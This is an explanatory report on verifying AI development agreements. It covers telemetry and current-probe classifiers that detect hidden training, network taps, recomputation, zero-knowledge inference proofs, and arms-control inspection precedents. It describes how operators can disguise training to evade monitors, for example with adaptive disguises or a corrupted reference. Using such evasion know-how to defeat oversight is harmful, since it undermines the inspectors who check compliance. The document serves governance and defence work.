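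Inference runs only a forward pass, while training adds a backward pass. For each token, a model with 10 billion parameters needs roughly 20 billion operations for the forward pass and 40 billion more for the backward pass, so training takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same text. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that an operator cannot avoid this extra energy use without giving up the weight changes that make it training. But a power meter doesn't count tokens, so a chip that ran at full power for an hour could have trained on some text or run inference on about three times as much. To tell which, an inspector needs to know either how the chip's power use varied over time or how many tokens it processed, from a reliable count.

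During inference, reading a prompt (prefill) keeps the processors busier than writing an answer (decode). A method that can tell training from decode may therefore still confuse training with prefill.

The chips' regular exchanges of data during training are another clue. Rahman and Tajdari found that training was harder to disguise on several GPUs than on one, partly because of these exchanges.

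### Teaching software to recognize training

Workload classification uses outside measurements to infer what kind of computing a machine is doing. Researchers usually run many known programs, record the measurements, and train software to recognize which patterns go with which kind of work.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power wires of one Nvidia H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models (4 to 21 billion parameters) and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models. The weight update was the most distinctive part of training.

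They then made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They gave the software examples of three disguises and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each disguise had been the one tested. The software detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48–88% under the other. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power during the update raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%. At those speeds, the 29-day run in the earlier example would take between 40 and 94 days, giving inspectors more time to find it.

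Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters built into GPUs, which measure quantities such as power, temperature and memory use but reveal nothing about the AI model or its data. They collected 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data center chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly labeled 3.1% of other work as training. When they tested it on a GPU model whose runs it had not learned from, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%.

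They also spent five rounds improving both the software and the attempts to fool it. The software averaged 92.2% accuracy on types of disguise it had not seen. It did worst on unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who had studied how it worked, detecting 43–87% of them. Once trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. An inspector would therefore want to keep the software secret and update it often.

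An operator normally controls the software that reads a GPU's built-in counters, so Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if hardware protects the readings from tampering. An inspector can own an external probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used, but somebody has to install it on the chips and guard it.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests whether software can recognize training when it has seen no other kind of work. The software learned only from power readings of one GPU training models from the Llama family. It classed training of Qwen, a different family of language models, as close to those readings, and inference and the training of an image recognition model as further away. Training of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. The result is encouraging for a rule about chatbot-style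 models, but the BERT case suggests there may be no sharp line between those models and related ones.

### Comparing a chip with its declaration

A classifier that works well on its developers' recordings may fail on someone else's. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software on new recordings from an H200. One caught all three runs of one kind of hidden training but labeled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4% of prompt reading but missed one of the three hidden runs completely.

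Kimpson instead tested software that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. An IAEA inspector similarly compares a plant with its design information. The software needs no examples of prohibited work, and a cheater has to make prohibited work closely resemble the declared work, rather than just look unlike training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current supplied to one H200 while it was idle, running inference or training a small language model with 168 million parameters. A coil around the supply wires took about 200,000 readings a second. Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and reduced each to 25 numbers describing the current's pattern but not its size. Kimpson fitted a model to windows in which the chip was idle, processing prompts or generating answers, then used separate recordings of declared work to set the threshold for flagging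 a window as unusual.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. The windows included training hidden in five ways that were new to the model.

Kimpson also ran the model as a continuous monitor over a day of recordings it had not been trained on. The monitor raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive overlapping windows. The recordings contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training among hours of permitted work, and the episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, and in the rest the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

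The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. It was doing inference for only about 28 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but the test was too short to rule out a true rate of several an hour.

An alarm means the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded every update. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspection, which obliges inspectors to investigate but does not prove a violation.

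The method depends on the recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. If the reference is incomplete, the failure may be obvious to an inspector. A monitor whose reference left out idling and prompt reading was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

A corrupt reference is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording the reference, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one version, Kimpson used recordings of idling to set the alarm threshold but left them out of the data the monitor learned from. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during the declared work.

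Inspectors would therefore have to watch the operator make the reference. They would also need to record it over several days, because a monitor using a brief reference from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. They could test the monitor by asking the operator to run known training. A working monitor flagged all such training, while the one that had missed the 188 episodes flagged 0.17% of it. But a monitor can pass this test and still miss training that looks more like declared work.

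Proposals for verifying nuclear warheads have a similar difficulty. Inspectors would compare each warhead with a template, a warhead they already believe to be genuine. The hard part is confirming that the template is genuine.

### From one chip to a cluster

None of these tests came close to the size of a frontier training run:

| Test | What it measured | Most GPUs in one test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
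| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, with an external probe | 1 | 97% accuracy in sorting training, inference and non-AI work |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in counters | 8 | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work |
| *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* | Built-in power readings | 1 | Training of a new language model family resembled the reference, and inference did not |
| Kimpson | Current, with an external probe | 1 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |

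A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 times as many chips as the largest of these tests. At that scale, a false-alarm rate that is tolerable on one chip would overwhelm inspectors. Even if every chip were doing permitted work, a 3.1% error rate would mislabel about 3,100 of them as training at any moment. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 100,000 monitors would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

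Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by ignoring isolated ones. A large training run would occupy thousands of chips for days or weeks, so they could look for alarms that persisted across many linked chips. This would work well if false alarms occurred independently. But chips in a cluster often run the same software, so an ordinary upgrade could set off thousands of false alarms together, and nobody can estimate that risk from tests on one chip.

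The volume of data is easier to manage. With two bytes per reading, a probe like Kimpson's produces about 400 kilobytes a second, so 100,000 of them would produce 40 gigabytes a second, or about 3.5 petabytes a day. A small processor beside each probe could reduce every window to its 25 numbers, though inspectors would then have to trust that processor.

Sensors might also work across a whole building. Kimpson mentions related work with two colleagues that simulated a data center's power use. In the simulations, software that had set its threshold using declared work detected training hidden within declared inference. A test on a real building would be much stronger evidence, because real power use also depends on changing customer demand.

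Even a perfect classifier would identify only the type of calculation. It could not tell inference for customers from inference within a reinforcement learning run, or a prohibited training run from a permitted one. To tell these apart, inspectors need to know which model the chips were running and where its outputs went.

### Network taps and recomputation

One way to find out is to record the data entering and leaving the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network tap on every link between a data center and the outside world. The tap would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator would keep the traffic itself.

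Suppose a customer sends a question and the model replies. Months later, the inspectors pick the hash of that exchange and ask for the data behind it. The operator cannot substitute a different conversation, because its hash would not match. He sends the data and the model he says he used to a secure cluster that both sides watch. The cluster runs the model on the question and checks whether it gives the same reply. Rerunning a random sample of declared work on trusted machines to check the results is called recomputation.

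Sampling makes this much cheaper than checking everything. If a fraction f of the declared work is false and inspectors recompute n pieces chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false piece is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In the earlier example, a training run of 10²⁵ operations took 0.8% of the annual chip-hours in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. If the operator declared those hours as inference, inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting the false declaration by recomputing about 290 randomly chosen chip-hours. The number of chip-hours they must recompute depends on the share that is falsely declared, not on the size of the cluster. This method is much better than random visits, which become less useful as clusters get faster. But the calculation assumes that inspectors can rerun any chip-hour they choose and that recomputation always exposes a false declaration.

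Reruns may not match exactly, even when the operator is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition. With four-digit rounding, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 1,001. A GPU may change the order between runs, and different GPUs may routinely use different orders. Inspectors would have to control the order or accept small differences, and each difference they accept leaves some room for cheating.

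Recomputation would show that the sampled work was genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps on outside links do not directly prevent a hidden job. The taps are meant to stop the operator from getting the results out. If he secretly trained a model, he could not send its two terabytes of weights through a tapped cable without leaving hashes that he would have to explain. If he used it to answer customers, the replies would not match those of the declared model. The weights would still be inside the building, so inspectors would also need to stop anyone from carrying out a drive or installing another link. Taps between the chips could provide more direct evidence of hidden training, because they would capture data from the calculation itself.

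The operator also has to store a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the format chatbots use to send replies adds about 200 bytes to each token. At 20 million tokens a second, a site would therefore add about 350 terabytes a day before compression, and the operator would have to keep each day's data for as long as the agreement required.

The inspectors have to trust the tap not to miss traffic, and the operator has to trust it not to leak secrets. Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival countries could both trust, and failed. No accepted method can prove that an electronic device has no hidden weakness.

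The 2026 design is meant to avoid the problem. A passive piece of glass splits the light in the fiber, so the operator can see every hash that goes to the inspectors and check that nothing else goes with it. Each side relies only on its own processors. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* says that engineers still have to find out whether manufacturers could make enough taps that handle a large site's traffic.

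No such system would be perfect. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a lower standard, under which any evasion must be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. The IAEA's idea of credible assurance is similar, and inspectors can provide that assurance by sampling. But negotiators would first have to agree on how large a hidden training run must be to matter.

### Compute accounting

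Compute accounting is meant to detect work that operators leave out of their declarations. In Baker and colleagues' version, inspectors use sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing the chips did. They also rerun some of the declared jobs on trusted chips to check the declaration. If the declared jobs account for less computing than the sensors indicate, the operator has to explain the difference. Seaborg's 1965 plan to measure an enrichment plant's electricity use had the same purpose.

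Suppose 100,000 accelerators use 800 million kilowatt-hours in a year, and inspectors calculate that the declared jobs and idling should have used 760 million. If each chip draws one kilowatt while working, the remaining 40 million kilowatt-hours would be more than enough for five training runs of 10²⁵ operations. But the gap is only 5% of the total, and an error in the calculation could also explain it.

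Inspectors would find it hard to make the calculation much more precise. A job of 10²⁵ operations takes 6.9 million chip-hours if the chips average 40% of their peak speed, but 9.3 million if they average 30%. The percentage depends on the model, the network and the programmers' skill. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's efficiency and power use among the problems researchers still have to solve.

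Recomputation can narrow the uncertainty because it lets inspectors measure a job's power use instead of predicting it. Kimpson mentions another study with the same two colleagues, which found that power measurements limit hidden computing much more tightly once inspectors can rerun the declared work. Inspectors therefore need both recomputation, to establish what the declared jobs were and how much power they needed, and the meter, to check whether the total power used left room for other computing.

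### Proofs of inference

Recomputation needs a trusted cluster that can hold the operator's model, but a cryptographic proof could remove that need. In November 2026 Anthropic's security researchers, working with academic and industry colleagues, released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a specific model produced a specific reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements to slow down AI development.

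The provider first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data calculated from the model's weights. If anyone changed the weights, they would no longer match the commitment. For each reply, the provider's software produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model turned this prompt into this reply, which lets a checker verify this without learning the weights.

The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the commitment took about 39 minutes to calculate and covered roughly 16 million requests. One H100 GPU could then prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes, thousands of times the size of the text, and an ordinary processor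 could check it in about 20 seconds.

Proving a reply took about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load in the tests. If 100,000 accelerators were busy serving customers, proving every reply would take another 7.2 to 9.4 million. Proving one reply in a thousand would take 7,200 to 9,400, and proving a random sample of a few hundred replies would take almost no extra computing. Proving every reply is therefore impractical, but inspectors may still be able to use proofs if the operator cannot predict which replies they will choose.

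A proof of inference is strong evidence only about the reply it covers. Inspectors could use these proofs to establish that the model serving customers was still the one the company had committed to before a pause, but this would not rule out that other chips in the building were training its successor, or that the company was saving the replies as training data. The proofs could still improve compute accounting by giving inspectors a reliable count of the tokens the declared model had handled.

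The software also needs further checking. The developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol does not accept false claims. They wrote a slow checking program in Lean and a fast one in another language, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Anthropic does not promise that the technical paper, the protocol in Lean and the working code describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

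The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would rely on repeated recomputation, cross-checks and physical monitoring until proofs of this kind became practical and could replace recomputation.

### The first pilots

Perrigo (2026), in the TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the people building these tools as a small group of engineers. Interest among researchers is wider. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed recomputation, analog sensors, zero-knowledge proofs and other ways for outsiders to get reliable evidence about AI systems.

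Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200 GPUs, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The company is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a machine's memory. Amodo hosted the GPUs for both Kimpson's experiment and Gargiulo and Kulp's, so the two results do not come from fully independent equipment, and repeating them elsewhere would be a useful check.

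Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration that covers only inference. Inference is easier to check because inspectors can rerun one reply without repeating the rest of the day's work, whereas each step of a training run depends on the steps before it. A successful pilot would show that honest inference passes the test on real equipment. The engineers would still have to invite skilled opponents to try to hide a training run, to learn whether the test catches cheating.

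The tools are not yet ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centers down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. Better instruments would let operators turn the data centers back on to serve customers.

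## What a closer look would give away

Inspectors can use a power sensor to find out that a chip was probably training a model. To learn which model it was running, and for whom, they would need the model's weights, the company's code and its customers' questions, or a machine that could examine these for them. An army or intelligence agency might also be using the same building, so a government could refuse inspectors even if it meant to keep the agreement.

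### Why honest states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control of any kind. An agreement works only if inspectors are likely enough to detect cheating that the inspected state would rather comply. But they must not learn so much that the other side would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

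Leaving out a discount for future gains, the first condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is what success would be worth to the cheat, and k is what the cheat gives up by trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, since a successful effort also becomes known.

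If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, the chance of detection has to be at least one in three. If G, the value of success, were 65 instead of 50, the chance would have to be at least one in two. A state that could safely allow only enough access for a 40% chance of detection could make an agreement in the first case but not in the second. If inspectors learned nothing except whether the state was cheating, the two sides could always find a level of access that worked, however tempting the weapon.

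Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of one security agency. That agency had hidden the weapons programs, but it also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. Another common explanation is that Iraq wanted its enemy Iran to believe it might still have them, but Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for this. They also conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this security problem, a claim that is much harder to establish.

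The secret a country wants to protect may also be a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the country was safe only while others did not know this.

The United States and the Soviet Union solved the problem once, in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized they could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. They later asked for access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would check whether each missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Both governments knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

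### Secrets in a cluster and in a centrifuge hall

How much inspectors learn by accident depends on what other secrets are "colocated", as Coe and Vaynman put it, with what they came to check. In a centrifuge hall, those secrets are mostly details of the centrifuges, and inspectors can do much of their work without learning them. For example, they can measure the share of uranium-235 in a gas sample, which doesn't reveal how the rotors were made.

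In a data center, the best evidence of the facility's purpose is often the model weights, which are also what a rival would most like to steal. Someone who copies two terabytes of weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a spy who learns the design of a centrifuge still has to build a factory.

A cluster also has more kinds of user. Because AI is what Vaynman and Volpe call "widely integrated", the same hall may serve a bank, a hospital and an air force. A complete record of the hall's work would give inspectors information about all three.

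Some checks reveal much less. Inspectors who count chips learn how much computing a country has, which is sensitive, but they learn nothing about its models. Scher and Thiergart proposed slow links between pods, which inspectors could also check without seeing any code or data. How much sensitive information a check exposes therefore depends on the rule, and checking rules about what a job was for exposes the most.

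### Daley's feedback loop

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks the two countries might want this to avoid surprises. But a country that expected a lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to give warning.

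To check such an agreement, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network records and chip usage records. The same information could also show them how quickly a country could assemble computing power for an emergency, where it has shortages and which sites do military work.

Even harmless-looking records could be revealing in combination. Dean and Larsen, for example, want regular reports from companies. If one company's reports showed its training falling sharply one month and its inference rising the next, a rival might guess that the company had finished a model and was about to release it. Daley warns that monitors could combine such figures with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and shipments of parts. They could also store the figures and analyze them again years later with better AI.

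Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A country that fears what the other country will infer from its data shares less of it, so the other country is less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite this doubt to demand more access, which makes the first country more worried about spying. Better analysis may not help, because software that is better at finding a hidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from the same data.

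Technical evidence cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept rather than seismological findings. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

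Each step in this loop has happened in some earlier negotiation, but nobody has yet negotiated an AI agreement where the whole loop could be observed. The missile treaty also shows that governments can escape the loop. American negotiators responded to the risk of spying by asking for less access and accepting more doubt, whereas in Daley's loop they would have asked for more access.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means using equipment and rules that give inspectors the evidence of compliance without the secret. The inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than trust them to ignore the rest. A simple example is the portable chemical analyzer that reports only substances on the treaty's lists. For AI, Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks of protected information in six narrow tasks, but says it remains a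 conjecture that monitoring of large clusters could be made filterable against a hostile state. A filter also would not affect what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

### Managed access in a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for letting inspectors into a sensitive site. In a challenge inspection, one member country can ask the OPCW to inspect a place in another member country where it suspects a violation. The host has to let the team in, but under managed access the host and the inspectors negotiate where the team goes and what it does there. Nobody from either country may serve on the team, although the accusing country can name an observer.

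The host can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Some of the measures that the convention permits would suit a data center much less well than a chemical plant:

| Measure | In a chemical plant | In a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Covering equipment (shrouding) | Hides a control panel while inspectors sample the pipes and drains | Hides the chips and cables, which inspectors need to count |
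| Logging off computers | Protects recipes and business records | Stops the work that inspectors came to check |
| Testing samples only for listed chemicals | Protects the rest of the recipe | Has no direct equivalent, because nobody has a list of prohibited programs |
| Letting inspectors choose some of the buildings at random (random selective access) | Limits what they see without letting the host choose | Works for a random sample of recorded jobs, if the records are complete |

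The last measure can be effective even though inspectors see only some of the rooms. Suppose a site has 40 similar rooms and the inspectors may enter any 10. They have a 25% chance of choosing one particular room. But if the prohibited work takes up four rooms, they have about a 70% chance of entering at least one of them, and the host keeps 30 rooms private.

A host that limits access must also make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, for instance, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. A look from the doorway is enough to show that a room has no reaction vessels, but an inspector cannot tell by looking at a rack of servers whether it is training a model.

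The timetable would also be a problem. At an undeclared site, a host that used all the time allowed could have five days between learning the location and admitting the inspectors. A site the size of Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than half that time. Inspectors are allowed to watch the exits and check some of the vehicles leaving, but not people or their private cars. That concession is reasonable at a chemical plant, where an employee could not leave with tonnes of nerve agent, but a data center employee could easily leave with a trained model on a storage drive.

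Governments have practiced challenge inspections for decades. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of the British Parliament, the UK defense ministry spent two years on six practice inspections at government sites to test whether it could show compliance and still protect its secrets. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no country has requested a real one since the convention took effect in 1997. Inspectors still train for them, and 13 took part in an exercise with live chemical agents in Slovakia in May 2025, but nobody knows how the procedures would work against a host with something to hide.

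### A yes or no from a warhead

Inspectors checking that a country has dismantled its nuclear warheads would have a problem closer to the one in a data center. They could identify a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal design secrets. Weapons scientists therefore developed information barriers, in which a detector measures the object, a sealed computer compares the result with an agreed standard, and the inspectors see only a yes or a no.

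*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes two such systems. CIVET runs jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for both sides to inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware to analyze a simplified radiation measurement. Designers keep these devices simple because both sides have to trust them, and the host could rig one to accept a fake or the inspectors could rig one to leak secrets.

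A yes-or-no answer carries very little information. At a thousand answers a day, inspectors would need about 44 million years to extract two terabytes of weights, even if every answer leaked one bit of them. But a few answers can reveal a lot if inspectors can choose the questions, because twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility in a million. The two sides would have to agree on the questions beforehand and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

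Countries have tested parts of this approach in realistic conditions. Researchers followed warheads until workers had taken them apart, measuring them at each stage (UK Government, 2005). In later exercises set at a fictional weapons laboratory, Norway played a country with nuclear weapons and Britain played one without them (UK Government, 2012). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) covers 15 years of similar work, including managed access exercises. In March 2023, an experiment at a former air defense site in Switzerland tested ways to confirm that a storage site had no nuclear weapons (UNIDIR, *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report*, 2023).

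All of this was preparation for future treaties, and the participants were on good terms. The exercises are good evidence that people can follow the procedures, but weaker evidence that the procedures would stop a rival from cheating or stealing a design.

### Analysis inside the data center

The system overview, a working draft by Cankaya, proposes something like an information barrier for AI. Network taps would send inspectors only hashes. If inspectors challenged a hash, the operator would feed the data behind it into isolated computers inside its own building. Those computers would rerun the job and check it against the rules. By default, inspectors would learn only whether there was a problem and which hashes it concerned.

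Neither side would have to trust the other's computers. The draft calls for at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, one trusted by the operator's side, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All the clusters would receive the same data, and a result would leave only if they all produced it. The inspectors' machine could still be rigged to leak one bit by returning a different result, so the two sides would need to set a limit on unexplained faults.

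The analysis might fit in as few as three racks, which guards could watch far more closely than a whole data center. The racks would need that protection because they would handle the operator's most valuable secrets, and according to the draft, a leak of even a few bits could matter. Putting the racks in a guarded room at every data center would create many places to guard, while sharing a few rooms between sites would mean moving the secrets out of the buildings that protect them.

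This design meets much of Daley's requirement, since the operator can check everything the inspectors receive. It also limits what the inspectors could learn later with better software, because they would hold hashes and not the data. They could still estimate how busy a site was from the number of hashes.

Its weakness is that inspectors could not tell from a "no" alone whether the cause was cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the checking software. They would need more information, as the IAEA did after it found the 84% particles at Fordow, and Daley's loop could start again. The draft recommends agreeing in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more, but leaves the details to negotiators.

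Nobody has built the complete system, though some of its parts, such as optical splitters, are ordinary commercial products. Cankaya published the draft partly so that specialists could find its mistakes, and it lists many open problems, including how to install the machines and supply their power securely.

### Jointly trusted machines

The alternative is a cluster that both countries trust and guard together. Baker and colleagues recommend small clusters that both sides can physically secure, and say engineers still have to build them. They also warn that verification without proper limits could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

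Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and expect most of the technical methods they studied to need years of research. They suggest that governments could often make up for missing technology by allowing more physical access. That may be practical for counting chips or checking cables. But for rules that depend on software, more access exposes more sensitive information, which the technology was supposed to prevent.

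Daley thinks rival countries should start testing such tools together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the ban on all nuclear tests, but their work took two decades. Daley wants much shorter cycles for AI, with tests that measure what each tool leaks as well as what it detects.

### Keeping military work elsewhere

Governments could also reduce the number of secrets in the building. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI data centers away from military sites, so that inspectors would see fewer things unrelated to the agreement. Coe and Vaynman's theory supports this, and they cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. Inspectors had extensive access to Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants, but the deal did not provide for monitoring the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Iran might have rejected a deal that opened those bases,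 because the United States could have used what inspectors saw there to choose targets.

An army can rent computing from a commercial data center hundreds of kilometers away, so distance alone would not separate military work from civilian work. Governments would also have to keep military jobs off the inspected clusters, which would be expensive for armed forces that already rely on commercial services. Even then, the building would still contain the company's own secrets, which a closer inspection could expose.

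The uninspected military sites would then be an obvious place to hide a training run. Leaving Iran's bases uninspected was less of a risk, because a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors were watching the declared plants that could make them. A military cluster needs only chips, electricity, code and data, and even one with 10,000 accelerators could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations within a year. Governments might therefore have to limit the number of accelerators at military sites and let someone count them, which would reveal less than inspecting the work done on them.

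## What an inspector can verify in a data center

Counting accelerators reveals few secrets, so rival governments could probably agree to it first. Suppose they have, and an inspector arrives at a site whose operator has declared 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, with eight in each. She has the operator's list of serial numbers, a floor plan, a network diagram and permission to enter every room.

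### Counting the chips

The inspector can check a sample of the 100,000 serial numbers. Under a scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, owners would report their chips and locations to a central registry, and inspectors would look for randomly chosen chips at each site. The sample size depends on how many missing chips would matter, and the formula is the same as for sampling declared work. To have a 90% chance of noticing that 1% of the servers are gone, she needs to look for ln 0.1 / ln 0.99, or about 230 servers. The table gives the sample size for other losses and assumes that four teams each take ten minutes to check a server. The last column uses the speed from earlier examples, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per accelerator.

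| Accelerators missing | Servers to check for a 90% chance | Time for four teams | Time the missing chips would need for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 22 | 1 hour | 3 days |
| 1,000 (1%) | 230 | 10 hours | 29 days |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,100 | 88 hours | 289 days |

A two-day visit is long enough for an inspector to detect the loss of 1,000 chips, but not of 100. She should read all eight serial numbers in each server she opens, because an operator could take one chip from each of 1,000 servers. That would leave gaps in 8% of the facility's servers, and a sample of 230 servers would almost certainly include at least one with a missing chip.

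Some servers will be away from their racks for legitimate reasons. If 1% are out for repair, that is 125 servers, as many as a thief would need to take to get 1,000 chips. So the inspector has to count the servers in the repair shop and storeroom as well as those in the halls.

An inspector who samples chips from the operator's list can discover that some are missing, but she can't discover extra chips this way because they aren't on the list. To look for those, she picks racks at random from the floor plan and checks that every chip in them appears in the registry. Financial auditors also check in both directions, from the books to the warehouse and from the warehouse to the books.

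A label can be forged, so the inspector also needs evidence from the chip. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, hold a secret cryptographic key. She could send each chip a random number, have it sign the number with its key, and check the signature against the manufacturer's records. She could check all 100,000 chips electronically this way. But anyone who extracted the keys could use other machines to produce the same signatures, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure against the most capable governments. To guard against this, she could open a random sample of servers. She could also run a short test program on them to see whether the chips are as fast as the declared type.

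An inspector's count of servers is valid only for the day she makes it. An operator with two sites could truck servers from one to the other between visits and have them counted twice. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting both sites on the same day, or by sealing the racks they have counted and leaving cameras at the exits.

### Power, cables and hidden rooms

Next she checks whether the building's power and cooling fit the declared chips. Suppose each accelerator, with its share of the server and network equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The electronics then need 140 megawatts, and the whole site needs about 182 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's typical ratio of 1.3 between site power and electronics power. She can read the ratings on the transformers and chillers and compare them with the meter reading.

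This gives her a rough upper limit on the site's computing. A 5% error in her estimate of the site's power needs would be about 9 megawatts, enough to run another 5,000 accelerators, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in 58 days. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations.

An inspector can compare the cables with the network diagram, and checking a sample may be enough. If the rules divide a site of 100,000 accelerators into pods of 128 with only slow links between them, the site has about 781 pods. An operator who secretly joined 10% of the pods would have a cluster of about 10,000 accelerators, and inspectors who checked 22 pods would have a 90% chance of finding one of those joined. They would be less likely to find a few illegal links, but joining a handful of pods would add little computing power. Inspectors need to check every cable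 leaving the building, because a single bundle can hold hundreds of fibers and an unused fiber looks the same as one in use. After the visit, only seals or cameras can show that nobody has plugged in another cable.

A hidden room can be hard to rule out because it could be small. A thousand accelerators, at 72 per rack, take up 14 racks, which would fit in a classroom. To find such a room, an inspector can measure the building inside and out, compare the results with construction drawings, and follow every large power cable and coolant pipe to its end. The racks would give off about 1.4 megawatts of heat, so they would need pipes or ducts large enough to notice. She would probably find the room if she could go everywhere. If the host covers equipment or closes doors, she can be less confident that there is no hidden room, but there is no standard figure for how much less.

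### Machines that are switched off

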